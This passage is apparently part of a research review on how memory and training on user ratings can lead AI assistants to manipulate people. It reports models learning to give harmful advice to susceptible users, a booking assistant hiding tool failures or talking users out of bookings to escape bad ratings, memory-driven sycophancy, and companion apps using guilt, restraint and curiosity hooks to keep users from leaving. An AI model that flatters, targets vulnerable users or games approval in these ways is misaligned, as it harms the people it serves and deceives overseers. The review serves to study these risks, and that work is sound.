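The model recognised susceptible users from a simulated memory profile. Each therapy conversation began with notes on the user's age, job, history, thought patterns and character traits. The model's instructions described these as notes it had compiled in earlier conversations, but another language model had invented them. The notes on one smoker recorded that he "tends to follow suggestions without questioning". Dash and colleagues found a similar entry in real ChatGPT memories, about someone who relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice.

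Williams and colleagues also tested other cues, this time with half of the users susceptible. In one test, the notes differed only in the person's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to target people who liked red, and learned faster than when the notes called susceptible users gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a word like "gullible" may have made the model more careful. The researchers had set up the test so that colour perfectly predicted susceptibility, but the result still suggests that keeping health, religion and politics out of a memory profile wouldn't necessarily remove every cue a model could use.

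The model could also learn to target susceptible users without notes. When a user's first message clearly revealed their susceptibility, it learned faster than it had with the notes. When the signs were subtle, it struggled in conversations with one reply but not in those with two. In the hardest test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to distinguish them by what they wrote next. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with ordinary users.

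With that error rate, the assistant would still gain more approvals than it lost if half the users were susceptible. In the example of 1,000 people, where only 20 are susceptible, it would gain 9 approvals and lose 98. Memory would therefore matter most when susceptible people are rare and a short conversation doesn't reveal who they are. It would also let the assistant recognise them from the first message of every later chat.

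This experiment meets three of the four conditions for manipulation in full. The notes gave the model knowledge of the user, training gave it the aim of earning approval, and users created the opportunity by describing a temptation. The feedback came from users as a group, so the model learned what worked on people with certain traits, not how one particular person had reacted before, which is what MERIT learns from. The main therapy experiment also gave each user only one reply, which makes it single-message tailoring. Williams and colleagues tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but this was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

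### Why safety training and filtering fell short

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up to 75% of the training data. The models did score better on public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users beyond what the facts support, so a developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the problem was solved.

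The tests detected harmful behavior poorly even without the added safety examples. When only 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as it had before training. The test questions did not include the notes that triggered its harmful replies.

The researchers also used GPT-4o mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried four versions of this filter, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the openly harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies by training on the borderline ones that remained.

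The filter stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, because the judge was instructed to treat hiding an error as deception and could see that the booking tool had failed. The assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. This also avoided a bad rating, and the judge often failed to recognise it as harmful.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

User ratings contributed to a similar problem in ChatGPT in April 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

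In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The April account describes user ratings as a normal part of training, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them.

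One of the other changes was meant to make better use of memory. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later experiments have measured memory's effect on sycophancy directly. OpenAI did not mention in either account that it had extended ChatGPT's memory to all past conversations two weeks before the update.

User approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update before release. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. If ratings reward flattery during training, a trial that relies on ratings is unlikely to expose it.

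OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' judgement, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes. It said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer users more personalisation, but it did not promise to stop training on ratings.

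OpenAI's accounts describe a general change in the model and give no sign that it singled out susceptible users. The change was so widespread that the problem was clear within two days. If the update had affected only 2% of users, the average ratings would hardly have moved.

### How users rated disempowering conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people less able to think and act for themselves. Two of the team's four members were from Anthropic. The team used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values.

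Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The potential for disempowerment was higher when users were more vulnerable, but this doesn't show that Claude singled them out, since people in a crisis also ask different questions.

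The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's words, or adopted its moral judgements, in ways that didn't fit their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore miss people who never discover that they were misled.

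The ratings are limited evidence because users chose whether to give them, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The study also examined each conversation in isolation, so it can't show what memory contributed.

Anthropic stresses in its summary that the users were "not being passively manipulated", because they asked for verdicts and scripts and Claude provided them. This describes the conversations fairly, but the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting also wanted the encouragement they received. Users' willingness doesn't remove the incentive to give them harmful replies, and may even create that incentive.

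Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model that learns from people's choices between replies. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and checked which replies the model scored highest. Selecting those replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much, so the model neither reproduced nor corrected for the leaning towards such replies in users' own ratings.

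### Whether the findings apply to real users and current training

Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, and simulated users may be easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulators too cooperative and uniformly more positive in their feedback. But *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made AI agents look more successful than they were with real people on moderately difficult tasks, and less successful on the hardest ones.

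Williams and colleagues trained on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, so the result depended on which replies the simulated users preferred. Generous ratings alone would not explain the targeting, because adding a point to every rating would have changed nothing. Better simulators could make the preferences more realistic. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that specially trained simulators match human ratings more closely than models merely instructed to act as users, the kind Williams and colleagues used. But the human ratings came from maths tutoring and document writing, so they are weak evidence of how someone tempted to gamble would rate a warning.

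Some evidence comes from real people. According to Williams and colleagues, Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that training on human feedback could lead models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and coding questions. The ratings of Claude suggest that some users reward replies that may harm them. Neither study shows a model targeting a susceptible minority, so the evidence for that still comes from simulation.

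Developers now also train models on examples that models generate from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central role. Much of that feedback has traditionally come from paid raters. A model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. Ratings from users are riskier because the model may have a memory profile of the person giving them.

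OpenAI was training on user ratings in April 2025, and Meta published its own method the same year. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get one. They then trained versions of a Llama model using this prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety.

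In a live test with real users, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more hearts than a version trained without them. Its tone became more "positive and bubbly", while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. A model trained with too much weight on hearts learned to end its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. Removing unsafe examples from the reward model's training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

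The 28% is an overall figure, so it does not show that the model treated susceptible users differently. But Meta's reward model scored each reply using up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, so the same reply could earn a different score with a different user. Hearts were especially common in conversations where people were bonding with the chatbot. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, which gives a company a commercial reason to train for hearts.

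## How memory makes assistants more agreeable

In 2025, OpenAI had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy in ChatGPT. Three papers from 2026 suggest that memory commonly increases sycophancy in AI models. The size of the increase depends heavily on the model and on how the software stores and presents memories.

### Two weeks of real conversations

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept all of a student's messages in one continuous conversation. On average, each student sent 90 queries and built up a history of 34,416 tokens, or roughly 25,000 words.

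The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, with and without these histories. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in each case other users had decided that they had. In one, a traveller goes to a free hotel and leaves a friend stuck in an airport for 17 hours. GPT-4o judged the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

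Jain and colleagues call this "agreement sycophancy" and distinguish it from "perspective sycophancy", in which a model mirrors the user's viewpoint. For example, an assistant could explain a tax policy to a conservative user in terms a conservative would choose, without telling her that she is right.

For the advice questions, the team gave the models three kinds of context. The first was the student's full history. The second was a memory profile, a language model's summary of that history in at most 20 sentences about the student's personality. The third was a set of synthetic chats of the same length, which ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks, with nothing about the student.

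| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with synthetic chats | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | not significant | not significant | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

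These changes are in percentage points, although the paper prints them with a percent sign. With a memory profile, Gemini's rate rose from 30% to roughly 75%. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with a profile in the main analysis, but an analysis pooling all kinds of context found a small rise of 5.8 points.

Llama became more agreeable even when the chats weren't the user's, so any long text may produce part of the effect that a real history has. That result covers only 17 of the 38 synthetic contexts, because Llama responded to the others with gibberish. GPT-5.1 became less agreeable when given synthetic contexts.

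Something other than memory may explain the large effect of the profiles. Each profile came with an instruction to answer in light of the user's personality, but the full history did not. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profiles. The students also rated how well Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini had understood their personalities, and the models did not agree significantly more with students who gave them higher ratings.

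Mirroring depended much more on what the model could infer about the user. Claude and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained policies on ten political topics, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views on a four-point scale. Having the student's history made no significant difference on average. But explanations matched a student's views more closely when the model had correctly inferred their politics. If the student rated the inference "very accurate", the match rose by about a quarter of a point for GPT-4.1 Mini and 0.4 for Claude. Although the students had mostly asked for help with study and daily life, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inference at least somewhat accurate, compared with 45% for Claude.

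The team tested mirroring only with full histories, so its results don't show whether a short profile would have the same effect. The participants were students who used the chatbot for two weeks, and the profiles came from a simple research method, not a commercial product.

### Memories chosen to provoke agreement

PersistBench, the memory test by Pulipaka and colleagues, covers more models but uses invented users. Each of its 200 sycophancy questions has an objective answer and comes with a list of memories that includes a strong or mistaken belief of the user's. The software adds the list to the model's instructions in a format based on prompts extracted from ChatGPT. Another model scores the reply from 1 to 5 for how far it defers to the belief, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure.

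The median failure rate across 18 models was about 98%. Three models, including Gemini 3 Pro, failed on every question. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, at 59%, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 82%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 83.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 87.5%.

These figures greatly overstate how often a user would run into the problem. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and kept those that also made other models fail. They also gave each model three tries at every question and counted the question as failed if any of the three replies was bad. On a single try, GPT-5.2 failed 36% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 failed 76% of the time.

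The comparisons with and without memory are more informative. Removing the memories lowered the average failure rate of five models to about 30%. Some of the remaining failures may be coincidences, because the judge could still see the user's beliefs and may have penalised replies that happened to match them. When the researchers gave models the memories of a different invented user, failure rates on a sample of questions fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. The models in this test were therefore responding mainly to the content of the memories, whereas Llama in the student experiment also responded to text that wasn't about anyone in particular.

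PersistBench also tests whether models bring up memories where they don't belong, and the median failure rate was 53%. In one example, a user asks for documentaries about deep-sea exploration and the assistant warns him about his fear of deep water, much like the chatbot that kept mentioning Brian Del Rosario's divorce. A model can be good at using memories and still be sycophantic. Gemini 3 Pro failed to make full use of helpful memories in only 4% of cases, but it deferred to the user's beliefs on all of the sycophancy questions.

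### When memory keeps the mistake and drops the correction

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to corrections that an assistant gave a user in an earlier chat. Its test, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and moral dilemmas. For each question, language models acted out an earlier conversation in which a user insisted on a mistaken view and an assistant politely disagreed. In one conversation, the user says that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine.

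The researchers then put the question to five models. Some runs included the whole conversation. In others, the models got only what one of three commercial memory services, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, had extracted from it. Developers can add such services to their own assistants. A reply counted as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without any context but now chose the user's wrong answer. The rates were highest on the moral dilemmas:

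| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 41% | 35% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 6% | 55% | 48% | 21% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16% | 70% | 61% | 32% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9% | 47% | 31% | 17% |

On science and medicine, no model exceeded 15% with any memory service, and GPT-5.2 stayed below 5%. Bensal and colleagues state that memory increased sycophancy in every condition, but MiniMax did slightly better on these questions with MemOS than with the whole conversation. A model may also treat a moral view as a preference to respect, which it could hardly do with a claim about DNA. The moral results are still worrying because people largely agree on the right action in the dilemmas used.

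Mem0 supplied an average of only 47 tokens of text per conversation for these dilemmas. Bensal and colleagues attribute its large effect to the way extraction records the user's claim and discards the assistant's objection. Suppose Joan, the payroll worker, had said that no employer would take her at her age, and her assistant had given her several reasons to doubt it. A service that stored only "User believes she is too old to be hired" would present her fear in the next conversation without those reasons.

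This explanation is a hypothesis, but several of the team's results support it. When the simulated assistant firmly challenged the user instead of agreeing, Zep's sycophancy rate on the moral dilemmas fell from 25% to 16%, while Mem0's barely changed, from 44% to 42%. Zep seems to keep some of what the assistant said. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 7%, which makes sense if Mem0 stores what users say.

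The shortness of the extracted memories does not seem to cause the sycophancy. The researchers replaced the memories with summaries of the conversation, some very short and some nearly as long as the original. Sycophancy was lower with summaries of every length than with the memories, and it didn't rise steadily as the summaries got shorter.

The wording around the memories also matters. With a minimal prompt, the whole conversation produced a sycophancy rate of 12.6% on the moral dilemmas. When the researchers presented the same whole conversation as a set of memories, the rate rose to 21.4%. Extracted memories presented the same way produced a rate of 31.2%. Models may give extra weight to anything labelled as a fact about the user, which would also fit the effect of the personality instruction in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

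Nobody outside the companies can inspect how commercial services choose what to store, so the explanation relies on such substitutions. The explanation could also apply to other assistants. The record of recent chats in Rehberger's ChatGPT profile, for example, left out ChatGPT's replies, so it would also have left out any correction they contained.

### Fixes and their cost to useful recall

Removing an assistant's memory would stop it from deferring to beliefs it remembers, but would also make it forget useful facts, such as that a user is vegetarian. Both teams therefore measured whether their fixes damaged useful recall. Pulipaka and colleagues counted how often a model made full use of the memories it needed, while Bensal and colleagues used a standard set of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about long conversations. Because the measures differ, the recall figures can be compared within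 each team's work but not between the two.

| Fix | Tested by | Sycophancy | Useful recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include only memories very similar to the question | Pulipaka and colleagues | 88% → 14% | 80% → 3% |
| Have another model choose the relevant memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | almost unchanged | 81% → 73% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken opinions | Bensal and colleagues | 41% → 27% | 74% → 73% |
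| Store the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages | Bensal and colleagues | 41% → 20% | 74% → 75% |
| Replace the memories with a summary of the conversation | Bensal and colleagues | 41% → 13% | 74% → 76% |

The strict similarity filter reduces sycophancy mostly by switching memory off. Having a model choose the relevant memories fails because a user's mistaken belief about a subject is usually relevant to questions about that subject, so the model includes it.

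Pulipaka and colleagues also tried several sets of written instructions. A program produced the most successful set by repeatedly revising the wording based on which replies had failed. These instructions required models to use relevant facts but never to treat a user's opinions as established truth. An assistant could suggest restaurants that suit a user's diet, for instance, but could not recommend mounted animals for a lodge on the grounds that the user considers taxidermy honourable. On average, the instructions balanced safety and recall well, but most of the benefit came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic.

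Summaries look best in the table, and they show that memory can be useful without producing this much sycophancy. Bensal and colleagues don't recommend them as a replacement yet, because their version can't reconcile a new summary with an old one, so contradictions would build up over months of use. When Mem0 stored the assistant's replies too, it often recorded the assistant's correction as something the user also believed. Her profile might then list both that she thinks she is too old to be hired and that she doesn't think so. The team tested these fixes only on Mem0. Even with summaries, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's moral view about twice as often as it did with the whole conversation.

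### Is sycophancy a form of leverage?

It isn't obvious that a sycophantic assistant has leverage over its user. It has no plan for her and isn't trying to change her beliefs, since it moves towards the ones she already holds. Jiang and colleagues' personalised chatbots even gave in to the people they were meant to persuade. Leverage also comes from knowing the user, and if Llama agrees more after reading chats about nobody in particular, the extra agreement can't come from that knowledge.

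But confirming a belief can strengthen it. Someone who asks "Was I wrong?" has some doubt, and a reply that finds no fault may remove that doubt. Joan only suspects that nobody else would hire her. If her assistant has stored this suspicion and treats it as fact whenever she asks about work, she could become certain of it without anyone intending it. This kind of agreement depends on stored information about her, as the experiment with swapped memories suggests. It may also serve an aim other than hers, if the company trained the model to earn users' approval.

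Mirroring seems more like leverage than general agreeableness does, because it increased only when the model had correctly inferred a person's politics. Users may also find it harder to notice and question an explanation that sounds like their own thinking than open flattery. But the students only rated how close the explanations were to their views. Jain and colleagues did not measure whether the explanations changed those views, or whether the more agreeable advice affected anyone's behaviour.

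By agreeing with a user, an assistant could also gain trust that later makes the user easier to persuade of something new. According to Jain and colleagues, Sun and Wang found in 2025 that agreeable behaviour increased people's trust in a chatbot when its manner was otherwise less friendly. None of the three memory studies tested whether people who trust an assistant for this reason are easier to persuade, and the two benchmarks involved no real users.

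Yazan and colleagues' warm, flattering assistant was less persuasive than their plain one, which is one reason to doubt that agreeableness makes an assistant more persuasive. But it had only a single chat with each person, and trust built over months of advice about someone's own life might have a different effect. A direct test would give two groups assistants that differ only in how readily they agree, let people use them for several weeks, and then have both assistants make the same argument for something the users had no opinion about.

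Even if trust didn't carry over, an operator could use agreement selectively. If it earned a commission on Joan's data analysis course, its assistant could agree with her when she worried that her skills were out of date, and disagree when she wondered whether the course was too expensive. Each reply would look like ordinary sympathy or advice, and only comparing many replies would reveal that the assistant agreed with her whenever agreeing helped the sale.

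## Companion apps that try to keep users from leaving

Companies market companion apps as a continuing relationship with a friend, partner or character. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI offers millions of user-created characters. Most such apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when people stay longer. Keeping Joan, the payroll worker, talking is a simpler aim than selling her a course.

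Users often say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, which clearly signals that they are about to go and gives the software a chance to reply first. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that people typed a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing companion. The share could exceed half in conversations with many messages.

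### Six ways to answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular companion apps. The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a prepared line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and identified six manipulative tactics:

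| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that the companion will suffer | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "I took a selfie today...Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
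| Restraining the user in role play | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on with the conversation | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, apparently because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, although the abstract applies it to all 1,200 farewells. The average for all six apps is 31%.

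The audit doesn't show where the tactics came from. A company might have written them into the chatbot's instructions, or trained its model to prolong conversations. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) notes that the makers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. But a model could also learn clingy behaviour from fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors chose popular characters at random, and a user who picks a jealous boyfriend character may expect him to object when they leave.

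The companions used these tactics after only four exchanges. The researchers opened a new account or conversation each time so that earlier chats would not affect the reply. The tactics therefore did not depend on a long history with the user. For example, a companion can say "You're leaving already?" knowing only that the user is about to leave.

### What kept people in the conversation

To find out whether such replies hold real people, the team had 1,161 participants chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, whether they would want to stop using it:

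| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something to miss | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint in role play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

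The paper's claim that manipulation increased engagement by "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. The baseline was very small, and people stayed only about 80 seconds longer. Some of the increase may have little to do with manipulation. Jessie's hint was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", so anyone who wanted to hear it had to stay for another message, while the polite goodbye didn't call for a reply. A friendly question about the user's evening might also have kept people talking, but the experiment didn't include one.

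Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after all five tactics, but not why they spent more time, which suggests that they complained in short bursts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

Politeness seems to have played a part as well. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing and found that 43% of them answered politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving. After Jessie grabbed one participant's arm in role play, the participant offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST". When Jessie claimed to exist only for another participant, that person replied "you're going to stop existing lol".

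The needy and forceful replies damaged people's opinion of the fictional company most, making them more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint kept people longest in the earlier experiment, yet it had no significant effect on any of these ratings, even though readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only cancellations and complaints might see no reason to remove it. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a talk about the same research, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they perceived a manipulative intent. Teaching users to recognise the tactic might therefore make it less effective.

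In another experiment with 1,160 Americans, the hint worked equally well whether people had talked to Jessie for five minutes or fifteen. This is weak evidence that such tactics don't depend on a relationship, because the conversations differed by only ten minutes and the team tested only the hint, which relies on curiosity. Guilt is more likely to need a history. De Freitas and colleagues had expected it to have little effect on people who had just met Jessie, and they leave open whether it would work after longer or more intimate contact.

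### What a remembered relationship could add

Suppose a companion app had stored that Joan feared losing her job and felt low on Sunday nights. Its hint could become "Before you go, I've been thinking about the merger." She would find that harder to ignore than a selfie from a stranger, and the app could save it for the nights when she most wanted company.

A goodbye gives a companion app unusually clear feedback, because the app can measure how many seconds pass before the user leaves. A sales agent may wait a year to learn whether a customer renews. After fifty goodbyes, the app's records could give a fair indication of whether curiosity or guilt keeps a particular user longer. None of the studies of companion apps shows a company keeping such records.

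Companion apps often behave differently once an account has a history, as Juneja and Lomidze (2026) point out in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. Before raising sensitive subjects with Replika, the researchers therefore had nine simulated users each spend 40 exchanges telling it about their family, work, friends and worries. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played these users, who included people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and eating disorders. The conversations then turned to 25 risky situations and produced 1,674 pairs of messages.

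GPT-5 classified 91% of Replika's replies as supportive or mirroring and 15% as harmful, with some replies in both groups. Replika rarely set a boundary or changed the subject. When a user with an eating disorder planned to go a whole day without food, Replika promised to support her in sticking to it. In conversations where a depressed user was withdrawing from other people, 47% of the replies were harmful. In one such conversation, Replika wrote, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." Such a reply could keep a user for much longer than a hint made when they say goodbye, because someone who drops their friends has more reason to come back to the app.

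The study doesn't show that the shared history caused these replies, because the researchers didn't test the same situations on a fresh account, and the user's latest message often revealed the weakness anyway. The 15% is also uncertain, since GPT-5's judgement of whether a reply was harmful differed from the human judgement in 13% of the 250 pairs the researchers checked. The problem extends beyond Replika. When Juneja and Lomidze ran the same test on Character.AI, GPT-5 rated 36% of the replies as harmful.

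Real users have reported similar behaviour. For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 35,390 excerpts from conversations with Replika that 10,149 people had posted on Reddit between 2017 and March 2023. They coded 2,000 by hand and used GPT-4o to label the rest. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by Replika. Of the harmful cases, 6.2% involved control and 3.5% manipulation, so manipulation appeared in about 1% of all excerpts.

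In one example of control, a user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". In examples of manipulation, it acted jealous when users mentioned their human relationships, and asked a user who had run out of coins for a virtual necklace. These replies exploit the relationship but require little stored information about the user. Replika also ignored or dismissed people's feelings about twice as often as it tried to control them. When one user mentioned that their daughter had been bullied, it remarked that it was Monday and time to go back to work, and a companion that follows the current conversation this poorly would probably struggle to exploit earlier ones.

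Newer models may be better at both. The excerpts are also a poor guide to how common each behaviour was, because people post the conversations they find funny, moving or upsetting. A screenshot of a few messages rarely shows whether a reply drew on something the user said months earlier.

A shared history can also make a companion app harder to leave, even if the app sends no manipulative messages. Knox and colleagues reproduce a post from a Replika user who worried about what would happen to his companion if he could no longer talk to it. He had read that if he deleted his account, "everything that transpired between you two ceases to exist", and he wasn't willing to take that chance. Other users have described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. Although guilt had no measurable effect on whether people stayed with Jessie after 15 minutes, it might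 keep someone from leaving a companion after two years.

The post also shows how much some people value what they have shared with a companion. If the company regularly wiped the companion's memory to protect users, these people would lose something they care about.

### Four weeks with and without memory

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, helped run a direct test of what memory adds to such a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began the conversations, 999 had a model with memory, meaning that its context included summaries of their earlier chats, covering facts, preferences, emotions and the model's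 advice. The other 997 had a model that started afresh each day.

When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average answer of 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for people whose model did not. Memory did not make the model significantly more likeable, engaging or helpful, and it had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. But it did lead people to see the model as slightly more like a friend and less like a tool (by 3 points out of 100), and to say that AI assistants seemed more conscious (by 4.5 points).

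The model's manner had a larger effect. The researchers altered its internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing a reply, to make it seek a relationship with the user or avoid one. The relationship-seeking versions were warmer, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers compared these versions with the ones that avoided a relationship:

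| Outcome (0 to 100) | Effect of seeking a relationship |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

But the appeal of the relationship-seeking versions faded. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions in the first session and only 4 points more in the twentieth. Across all versions, 23% of participants grew sadder about the conversations ending while liking the model less. Kirk and colleagues treat this combination as a sign of dependency, and estimate that one more person shows it for every 23 who talk to a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. The combination isn't a diagnosis of addiction, and the sadness rose mainly in the final week,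 when people were about to lose access.

Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version still rated it 13 points higher for remembering them than those with a colder version. This may be why real memory added so little. A companion app could therefore use tone alone to get some of the benefits of seeming to know its users.

At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. They reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left without doing so. In an app like PolyBuzz or Talkie, attached users may therefore be the most likely to say goodbye, and so to receive a reply designed to keep them from leaving.

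This trial is the best evidence so far that memory alone does little to make people attached to an AI model. But the researchers paid people to hold short conversations on a schedule, and nobody instructed the model to use its memory to keep them talking. To test the danger to someone like Joan, researchers would have to vary both the model's memory and its reply to her goodbye. They could then see whether a hint about the merger keeps her talking longer than a generic hint.

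### Dependence, loneliness and relief

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, this time with ChatGPT, by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was assigned a mode (text or one of two voices) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice). The researchers did not compare ChatGPT with and without memory.

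On average, people ended the month slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start but did not control how long each person chatted, so heavier use could have made people lonelier, or growing loneliness could have led them to chat more.

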